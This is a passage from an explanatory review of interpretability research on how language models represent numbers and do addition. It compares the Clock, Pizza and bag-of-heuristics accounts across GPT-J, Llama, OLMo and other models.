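| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

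When slow waves were removed from the feed-forward layers, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. When fast waves were removed from attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its remainders. The accuracies in the last column show that this division is not strict. Removing fast waves lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points in attention alone and by 2 in the feed-forward layers alone, but by 73 in both together. The feed-forward layers must therefore supply remainders too, and the model can do without theirs only while attention still supplies them.

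The same network trained on these sums from random weights reached 94.44% accuracy. Its embeddings had no spikes at the usual periods, and its answers were often off by one, as expected if it estimated size without checking remainders. The smaller GPT-2 reached perfect accuracy when given frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model. But those embeddings also encode size, and Zhou and colleagues did not test them with the periodic part removed, so the gain may not be due to the periods alone.

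Fine-tuning could also have changed how GPT-2-XL adds. Zhou and colleagues found similar fast waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they prompted with four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93% were off by a multiple of 10. Later studies have mostly intervened on models without fine-tuning them first.

### The Clock procedure in GPT-J

The Clock adds $a$ and $b$ by rotating around a circle, first by $a$ and then by $b$. For 37 + 58 on the circle of period 10, the rotations are 3.7 and 5.8 turns. Whole turns make no difference, so these are equivalent to 0.7 and 0.8 of a turn. Together they end at 0.5 of a turn, which means the answer ends in 5. On the circle of period 100, the same sum ends at 0.95 of a turn, which gives the last two digits, 95.

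Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this procedure in three unmodified models, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They examined GPT-J most closely, because its feed-forward layers have the simplest design. In their account, it adds in these steps:

1. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
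2. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$.
3. Feed-forward layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads were enough to reproduce 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these carry the helices for $a$ and $b$, five pass the finished helix for $a+b$ directly to the output, and four do some of both. If GPT-2-XL has heads like the five, Zhou and colleagues may have seen remainders in the output of attention because late heads were passing on what feed-forward layers had computed earlier.

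To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the hidden states for $a$, patched in the fitted curve instead of the actual state, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer. For comparison, they also patched in the full state, its first nine principal components, the helix's circles without its line, and a polynomial in $a$. The table gives the largest effect of each replacement at any layer, as a percentage of the largest effect of the full state.

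| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a / 5$, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$, for even $a$ | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

In GPT-J, the helix recovers 86% of the full hidden state's effect on addition, compared with 74% for the principal components. Most of the helix's effect comes from the circles, since leaving out the line makes little difference. The helix still works on numbers left out of the fit, but a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no effect. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state does about as much damage as removing the whole state. These results are good evidence that GPT-J relies on these directions when it adds.

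The plain principal components do better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation, so the hidden states contain something useful that the helix leaves out. This may be partly because the fitted helix has only the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, while the last digit of $1.5a$ for even $a$ repeats every 20 integers and the last digit of $a/5$ rounded down repeats every 50. Missing periods cannot explain the result on the equation, where the model only has to copy $a$.

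These interventions show that the helix carries the information, but not that the model rotates it. Any reconstruction that lets later layers identify $a$ would restore the answer, however those layers compute the sum. The evidence for the Clock comes from the last token, where a helix for $a+b$ fits the hidden states well. With nine parameters, it fits better at some layers than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which they think may use a modified procedure.

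Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles to tolerate errors. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors explains 99.7% of the variance. But the numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833, so the unexplained 0.3% corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.003 \times 833} \approx 1.6$ integers. If the errors are independent, adding two positions increases this to about 2.2, and the result is within half an integer of the right answer only about 18% of the time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the fitted line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

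GPT-J's errors are consistent with this. Its wrong answers were 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The model apparently gets the last digit right and then outputs the wrong number among those with that last digit.

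### Many narrow rules

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides much of the research on arithmetic in language models into two camps. One holds that models follow an algorithm such as the Clock, and the other that they combine many rules of thumb. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for the second view, based on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models.

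They analyzed individual neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, from the hidden state, then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a recognizable pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand falls in a certain range or when the numbers leave a certain remainder after division.

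An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. No rule gives the answer by itself, but each adds a little to the correct token's score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. They regard the Fourier components that Zhou and colleagues found as only part of the mechanism.

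The two accounts overlap because the same neuron can fit both. For example, a neuron with activation $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$, where $s$ is the sum, is most active when the sum ends in 5, less active for 4 and 6, and negative for sums ending in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. A researcher looking for rules could correctly describe it as detecting sums that end in 5 or nearby digits, and one looking for circles could correctly describe it as one coordinate of a period-10 circle. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which applies the same classification to sums in symbols, words and code, also has categories for remainders and ranges.

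Both studies include GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted straight lines and waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 to the inputs of its 4,587 most important neurons. Replacing the actual values with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance, so periodic functions account for much of what these neurons do. The share of neurons that match some rule is therefore not enough to show which account is right.

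The bag-of-heuristics and Clock accounts differ on how the neurons work together. A bag of heuristics needs no particular organisation, as long as enough rules favour the right answer. The Clock requires neurons with the same period to write into the same plane, in such proportions that their combined output points to the sum. A 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B therefore compared the accounts by checking where each neuron writes.

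### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the twelve months as a circle, but its errors suggest that it doesn't answer by moving around that circle. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count passed December. Passing December would make no difference on a circle, where moving from November to March is no harder than moving from January to May.

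To find where the model computes the answer, they used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the hidden state so that swapping only that part between two prompts has a predicted effect. For example, swapping the part for the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number of months worked more than 93% of the time. Just after the feed-forward part, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the answer could be swapped instead. Weekdays and hours showed the same pattern.

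Layer 18 therefore combines the inputs. The month circle is visible throughout the network at the starting month's token, but at the last token no reliable circle appears until layers 22 to 25. So the model seems to combine six and August before it places the answer on the month circle.

Feucht and colleagues showed what layer 18 computes by swapping results between ordinary arithmetic and questions about months. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model tended to answer February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. The patch worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without one. For weekdays and hours, the corresponding patches worked at least 40% of the time.

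In the other direction, they patched the result for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. Questions with the answer September gave 9 or 21, depending on the number of months added, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, patching still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, it had computed 30 for "twenty months after October" but failed to convert it to June.

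Sometimes the patched model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) also make this error likely because they all divide 100. This puts 14 and 114 at the same point on every circle, so only some other component could distinguish them.

### Steering the sum

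To test the decimal circles directly, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to find the directions for each period, then used those directions to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. To change the sum to $n'$, they set the two coordinates for period $T$ to

$$\left(\alpha\, r_T \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \ \alpha\, r_T \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the centre of the circle and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. For "four months after March", the original sum is 7, so steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, the model's answers followed the chosen sums for every task. Since the probes had never been fitted to months or weekdays, this is strong evidence that the same decimal directions matter in all of them.

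However, the intervention used $\alpha = 10$, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. It also failed on some prompts, working for most targets on "seven months after January" but hardly at all on "three months after January". Levy and Geva similarly had to enlarge their digit circles. The patches between tasks needed no enlargement, so the claim that the model computes a numerical sum does not depend on the scaling. The probe directions probably capture only part of the information that later layers use, and the rest still favors the original answer.

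### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mainly into the directions for the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The table shows the model's accuracy under different interventions, with the cyclic tasks limited to counts of up to one full cycle.

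| Task | No change | Only the 28 active in the layer | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

These 28 neurons do most of the arithmetic in layer 18, but the model doesn't rely on them alone to add. With all 28 set to zero, it still gets 24% of ordinary sums right, compared with about 0.5% by guessing. With only these 28 active in the layer, most of the new errors occur when both numbers are large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

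The neurons fall into groups by period. Those in the period-5 group are active at every fifth sum and write into the plane of the period-5 circle, and likewise for the other periods. For "four hours after 18:00", each group's outputs add up to a vector that points approximately to the remainder when 22 is divided by that group's period. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Setting only these two to zero moves probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

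This is the kind of coordination that the Clock requires and a bag of unrelated rules does not. It also suggests how the model may carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In Llama's feed-forward layers, each neuron forms two weighted sums of the hidden state, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting time mainly from one sum and the number of hours mainly from the other. Multiplication is what the trigonometric identity for adding angles needs. A single product is not enough, because

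$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\alpha-\beta),$$

and the second term has to cancel against the output of other neurons. That would explain why several neurons share a period, although the real activations are less regular than pure cosines. In ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both sums, so the identity describes that case less directly.

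The helix for $a+b$ in the earlier study did not include the periods of 20 and 50, which may also help explain why it had less effect in this model.

### How far the result reaches

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this mechanism as a general and reliable algorithm for addition, and as a reason to trust Llama on unseen sums as long as the mechanism still controls the output. In Feucht and colleagues' own tests, it often doesn't, and the model computes a correct sum but then gives the wrong month. Accuracy also depends heavily on wording. The model got only 19% right when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

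Weekdays are harder to interpret than months. The patching results fit best if Monday counts as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model, and only questions about counting forwards. The sums were small, at most 36 for months and 200 for ordinary addition.

The experiments show that the sum does not depend on rotation around the month circle, but they do not explain how the model gets the number 8 from "August" before adding or turns 14 into February afterward. The model may still use the circle for these conversions.

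Adding long numbers takes further steps because a model writes the sum in several tokens. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), separate groups of neurons handle the units, tens and hundreds, and some other mechanism probably handles carries. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied carries in Qwen3-4B, which writes sums one digit at a time. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and examined the final layer. The hidden states formed ten clusters according to the digit the model was about to write, and within each cluster they separated by the carry from the columns to the right.

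Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the columns to the right of the current digit add up to 14 and 11, the quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error would not change that carry, but if the quantity were 1.98, the same error could raise the carry to 2. As expected, the model's errors clustered near such thresholds. The ten clusters in the final layer are unsurprising because that layer has to select one of ten digits. However, the continuous carry has no counterpart in the studies of small sums, so the 28 neurons cannot fully explain how language models add.

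### A head start in learning to add

If models use readable remainders to add, a model that already has them should learn addition faster. Fu and colleagues tested this with two of their 300-million-parameter Transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the Unigram Replace text, in which a random draw replaces each number. They fine-tuned both on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers and tracked accuracy on 5,000 examples. The model trained on ordinary text learned much faster at both lengths.

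Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to better geometry, both in the spikes and in the readable remainders. The spikes are an unlikely cause, because the two models had nearly identical spectra before fine-tuning. This also shows that spikes alone do not provide the head start.

The readable remainders could be the cause, but so could many other differences between the models. The second model could not have learned from its altered text which numbers are larger, how people count, or that 3 + 4 is followed by 7 more often than by 12. Its training on that text also did little to make it distinguish between input numbers. During fine-tuning, its attention and feed-forward layers had to learn what the other model's layers may have already partly learned.

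Exchanging only the embeddings would be more informative. Researchers could give the Unigram Replace model the ordinary model's number embeddings and leave its other layers unchanged. If it then learned as fast as the ordinary model, the advantage would lie in the embeddings. To separate remainders from size, they could remove from those embeddings the directions that distinguish last digits, and compare the effect with removing the same number of other directions. An easier check would be to compare learning speed across the other altered texts, which left last digits readable to very different degrees. If readable remainders explain the advantage, learning speed should rise with kappa.

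### Where a structure comes from and what it does

Causal evidence about addition doesn't establish where the circles came from. The tests on Llama's 28 neurons would give the same results whether its decimal circles came from prices and dates, from the way the tokenizer splits long numbers, or from sums in its training text. Evidence about origin doesn't establish use either, since the circle of months and the decimal circles can both come from text, but the model adds with only the decimal circles.

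In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with frozen embeddings, the model added using structure that the embeddings had already acquired from text. In ordinary pretraining the embeddings are not frozen, so learning to add can also change them. Once later layers use a circle in the embeddings to predict the answers to sums, training adjusts the embeddings to reduce errors in those predictions. A circle that began as a by-product of notation can then become more regular because the model uses it to add.

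## Whether similar geometry in different models shows a shared algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in three models and took them as evidence that all three add in the same way. Written out in steps, the general argument is:

1. Different models have closely similar number geometry.
2. A shared way of adding would explain this.
3. Nothing else explains it as well.
4. So the models probably share an algorithm for addition.

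Most of the evidence about text bears on step 3, but steps 1 and 2 have problems of their own.

### How closely the embeddings match

Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which does not require the models to have matching coordinates. RSA computes how similar the vectors of every two numbers are within each model, then measures how well these similarities agree between models. For every pair of models, agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

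Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the Fourier frequencies of each model's number embeddings by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. A thousand integers have about 500 distinct frequencies, so two unrelated lists of 63 would share only about eight. They chose 63 because it is the largest cut-off with perfect agreement, which makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, but chance would not produce perfect agreement at any cut-off near that size. At cut-offs above about 250, the rankings for random word pieces agree better across models than those for numbers, probably because the weaker frequencies of the number embeddings are mostly noise.

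The similarity is therefore real, but random word pieces are a weak baseline because they have no natural order and little in common. Other ordered families, such as years, might also be more similar across models than random word pieces are. Decimal notation could also account for much of the agreement on frequencies. Any function of a number's last two digits has power at no more than 50 frequencies, the multiples of 1/100, and slow variation with the number's size adds power at the lowest frequencies. All eight models also have one token for each integer from 0 to 999 and were trained mainly on English, so they share most of their input structure.

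RSA scores can also understate or overstate how similarly two models work. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four artificial neurons, each of which responds to points on half of a circle. Rotating the neurons' preferred directions together does not affect how well a linear readout can recover the point, but it makes the similarity between two points a quarter turn apart vary between 0 and 0.5. The Phi models' lower scores therefore need not mean that their embeddings work differently. Conversely, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) warns that two models can match on RSA even when quite different circuits produce their behaviour.

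### OLMo 2 32B

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, by Kadlčík and colleagues, reports the known exception to the shared pattern. The number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B lack the regular waves found in the other models, and a probe for sine waves does poorly on them. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so the perfect agreement they found does not cover this case.

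OLMo 2 32B is nevertheless good at arithmetic. It got 0.05% of additions wrong on numbers below 500, and 0.37% of subtractions wrong on numbers below 1,000. OLMo 2 13B, which has the waves, got 0.21% of additions and 0.17% of subtractions wrong.

This is a better counterexample than the LSTM to the claim that text necessarily produces the geometry, because the largest model in its family is unlikely to predict text poorly. But the exception concerns regular waves, and the embeddings may still have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. It is also consistent with the weaker claim that text favours the geometry but sometimes fails to produce it.

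The exception, OLMo 2 32B, also complicates the claim that models share an algorithm. If it adds in the same way as the other models, that method does not need regular waves in the embeddings. The model might build its circles in later layers, for example. If it adds differently, then models that add well do not all share an algorithm.

### What a shared algorithm would predict

A shared algorithm based on circles would explain why models have circles, but not necessarily why they have the same ones. McCracken and colleagues describe a general template for addition modulo $n$, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. A network picks a few frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$ at random and gives each candidate answer $k$ the score

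$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}\right).$$

Every term equals 1 at the correct answer, while the terms tend to cancel at other answers. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with $n$. For $n = 59$, the bound implies that five random frequencies have a 90% probability of putting the correct answer ahead of all others by at least 0.5, out of a maximum score of 5.

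Two networks can follow this template with quite different periods, so the template alone does not predict that periods 2, 5 and 10 will recur across models. Their recurrence is predictable from decimal notation, whether the models learned the periods from ordinary text or from sums.

Even when a single network learns the same task in two vocabularies, it can represent the same number at different positions. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained small Transformers on addition modulo 113 in two "languages" that shared no tokens. The hidden states for the answers in both languages occupied nearly the same few dimensions, but the vectors for the same answer in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When the networks also had to give the larger of two numbers, the similarity rose to 0.843.

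Addition modulo 113 does not determine which number is which. If every input $x$ becomes $kx + \delta$ and every answer $c$ becomes $kc + 2\delta$, all the sums remain correct, and there are 12,656 such relabellings. Finding the larger of two numbers depends on their usual order, which rules out every relabelling except the one that leaves all numbers unchanged. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares models number by number, so high scores require something that fixes each number's position, and modular sums alone do not. Ordinary addition allows fewer relabellings because carrying depends on size. But the order, frequency and digits of numbers in text also fix their positions, without any addition.

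### Two algorithms or one

The Clock and the Pizza show the opposite problem, in which the same circles may serve different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer Transformers on addition modulo 59. One version had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both usually placed the numbers on circles. With $w = 2\pi f/59$ for a circle of frequency $f$, the Clock gives the candidate answer $c$ the score

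$$\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The Pizza starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which lies closer to the centre the further apart they are. Its score is therefore

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\,\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so the midpoint of each pair is the centre. The Pizza algorithm therefore cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 using that circle alone and needs other circles. The network with constant attention got 32.8% of sums right using only its strongest circle, and 91.4% using its three strongest.

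Zhong and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the algorithms. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among sums with the same $a-b$. It should be low for the Pizza, and it was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two input vectors. It should be high for the Pizza, which averages the inputs and so treats them alike, and generally lower for the Clock, which multiplies them. It was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

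Comparing how well each formula fits the scores is a weaker test, because the two formulas share $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of their variance when the sums cover the circle evenly. The Clock formula would therefore fit the scores fairly well even if the network used only the Pizza.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of Transformer use one algorithm. They studied 703 networks with one hidden layer and grouped neurons by frequency. In both kinds of Transformer, the inputs to each group formed a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They found this disc even in one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks. A simpler network that received the two number vectors side by side formed a torus instead, and the disc is a linear projection of that torus. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and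 colleagues described it, is possible but does not arise naturally.

This is strong evidence that the two Transformers begin the calculation in the same way. It does not remove the difference in how their final scores depend on $a-b$. Whether this makes two algorithms or one depends on how finely one describes them:

| Level of description | What counts as the same algorithm |
|---|---|
| Answers only | A lookup table, the Clock and the Pizza |
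| Use of periodic components | The Clock and the Pizza, but not a lookup table |
| How the network combines two points | Only networks that all multiply, or all average |
| Which neurons do the work | Hardly any two separately trained networks |

Networks that use the same method can still implement it differently, with practical effects. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and varied how the learning signal was spread over the neurons. All the networks that learned to add used the same periodic method, but one training rule concentrated it in about 154 of 256 neurons and another spread it over about 254. The spread-out networks tolerated the loss of neurons better, while the concentrated ones later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

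Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define whether two networks use the same method relative to a chosen level of description. They make many variants of each network that keep its method, by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour. If two networks use the same method, the similarity of hidden states should not reveal which variants came from which network. They tested this on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods but 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure detects broad families as well as individual methods.

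The claim that language models share an algorithm is most plausible if it means only that they all use periodic components to add. Even if they do, a finding about the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B might not apply to another model.

### How much each observation should count

Suppose the geometry is 95% likely if models share an algorithm, and 90% likely from text alone if they do not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who gave both possibilities a 50% chance should raise the chance of a shared algorithm to

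$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51.4\%.$$

A better theory of the algorithm would raise the ratio to at most 1/0.90, or about 1.11, even if it predicted the geometry with certainty.

Examining more models adds only modest evidence. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise a 50% probability to about 63%. But models trained on overlapping text with similar tokenizers are not independent, because the text probably affected them all in the same way.

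The calculation gives different results for spikes, readable remainders and causal use. The percentages in this table are invented for illustration, but the evidence supports their order.

| Observation in several models | Chance with a shared algorithm | Chance without one | Ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Readable remainders by 2, 5 and 10 | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
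| Same response to the same intervention | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

Spikes are almost worthless as evidence because they appear even in word embeddings and in raw counts.

Readable remainders are harder to get from text. Fu and colleagues found that simple word embeddings score far lower on last digits than published language models do. The higher scores may therefore require something beyond simple co-occurrence, which could be arithmetic, more text or a better network. Even if it is arithmetic, the models may use the remainders in different ways. A model can also learn to add without them, as one did with single-token sums.

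Causal evidence should count for more, because text alone does not determine whether later layers use a circle to add. Some interventions on other models agree with the results for GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, because these four did not fit the wave pattern of the others. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues pushed hidden states towards the wave pattern for the correct answer whenever a model was about to make a mistake. With the best setting at each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors in three models.

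Both experiments suggest that later layers can read periodic components, but the Clock, the Pizza and a collection of narrow rules could all do that. Directions close to Fourier components matter much less in Gemma 4 than in Llama 3.1 8B, which is some evidence against a shared mechanism, though the models also differ in that Gemma receives each digit separately. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models have the mechanism they found in Llama.

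### Correlations in the data or demands of a task

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose to tell where an arrangement came from by checking whether it matches how often the items occur together in the data.

The months are their example of an arrangement that does match. They trained a network to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle that matched how they occur together in the text. They call such features presence-coding because each one only marks whether something, such as the word "January", is present. When the network was large enough, it gave each month its own direction and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals also lay in order, and they stayed in order at sizes where the months no longer did.

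Prieto and colleagues contrast this with modular addition. Every pair of numbers occurs exactly once in that data, so no two numbers are correlated, yet the network still puts them on circles because its calculation uses their sines and cosines. They call these features value-coding. When they kept only the directions for these features and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with averages, accuracy was still 94%. It fell to 3% when they removed only the directions for these features.

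Comparing a model's geometry with co-occurrence statistics is useful for integers, but a match would be less conclusive than it is for months. Text contains sums, times tables and price lists, so co-occurrence between numbers partly reflects arithmetic that people have already done. Showing that a linear probe can read the sine and cosine does not help either, since the month circle has those coordinates too.

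A mismatch would be more informative than a match. If numbers that differ by a multiple of 7 did not share contexts more than other numbers do, correlations in text could not explain why remainders after division by 7 can be read from DeepSeek-V3, and a task would be the more likely source.

An arrangement that comes only from compression should weaken as models gain coordinates. But in the Llama 3 family, remainders by 3 become easier to read as the models grow. This is only limited evidence against compression as their source, because even the largest of the three models has far more tokens than coordinates.

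### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A useful comparison would keep the text the same and vary the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues did this on a small scale with networks that trained on the same sums and formed similar circles but produced different patterns of scores. With language models, researchers could freeze one set of pretrained number embeddings and train two sets of layers on sums, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. If the two sets combined numbers differently, this would show that identical embeddings are compatible with different algorithms in a realistic case. OLMo 2 13B and 32B would suit a similar study because they come from the same family but have very different number embeddings.

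The reverse comparison would hold the algorithm fixed and vary the text. Two models could be trained on the same decimal sums, one alongside ordinary text and the other alongside text in which people round to multiples of twelve. Researchers would first have to use interventions to establish that both models add in the same way. If the models' embeddings still differed in the way the texts do, the geometry would depend on the text.

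Both comparisons depend on applying the same interventions to several models. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) transfers activity between two networks, in both directions, and checks whether the receiving network behaves as it should. In a case study on number tasks, recurrent networks encoded numbers differently depending on the task. For addition, researchers could move the part of a hidden state that represents 23 from Llama into OLMo and see whether OLMo adds 23. A successful transfer would show that the two models hold the same information in forms that a simple map can connect, but not that they combine two numbers in the same way.

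To test how models combine two numbers, researchers need cases where the candidate algorithms make different predictions. For example, 3 + 8 and 5 + 6 both end in 1, but on a circle of period 10, 3 and 8 are opposite each other, while 5 and 6 are neighbours. If researchers kept only this circle in the model's representations of the two numbers, the Pizza algorithm would get no information about the last digit of 3 + 8 and a strong signal for 5 + 6. The Clock algorithm would get equally strong signals for both.

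Such tests can only compare algorithms that someone has thought of, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that there is no systematic way to choose the candidates. The result also depends on which changes to the network the researchers allow. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, counts the independent ways in which small changes to a network can alter its predictions. For addition modulo 11, a lookup table allows 1,210 and a single shared rule allows 10. But the same trained network gave either number, depending on whether the changes had to respect the shared rule. A comparison between models therefore has to fix the permitted changes in advance and use the same ones for each model.

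Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 were compared even though they use different tokenizers. A comparison of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 2 32B would be fairer because all three have one token for each integer below 1,000. If OLMo 2 32B gave the same result as the other two on the test with 3 + 8 and 5 + 6, that would suggest models can add in the same way even when their embeddings have different geometry.
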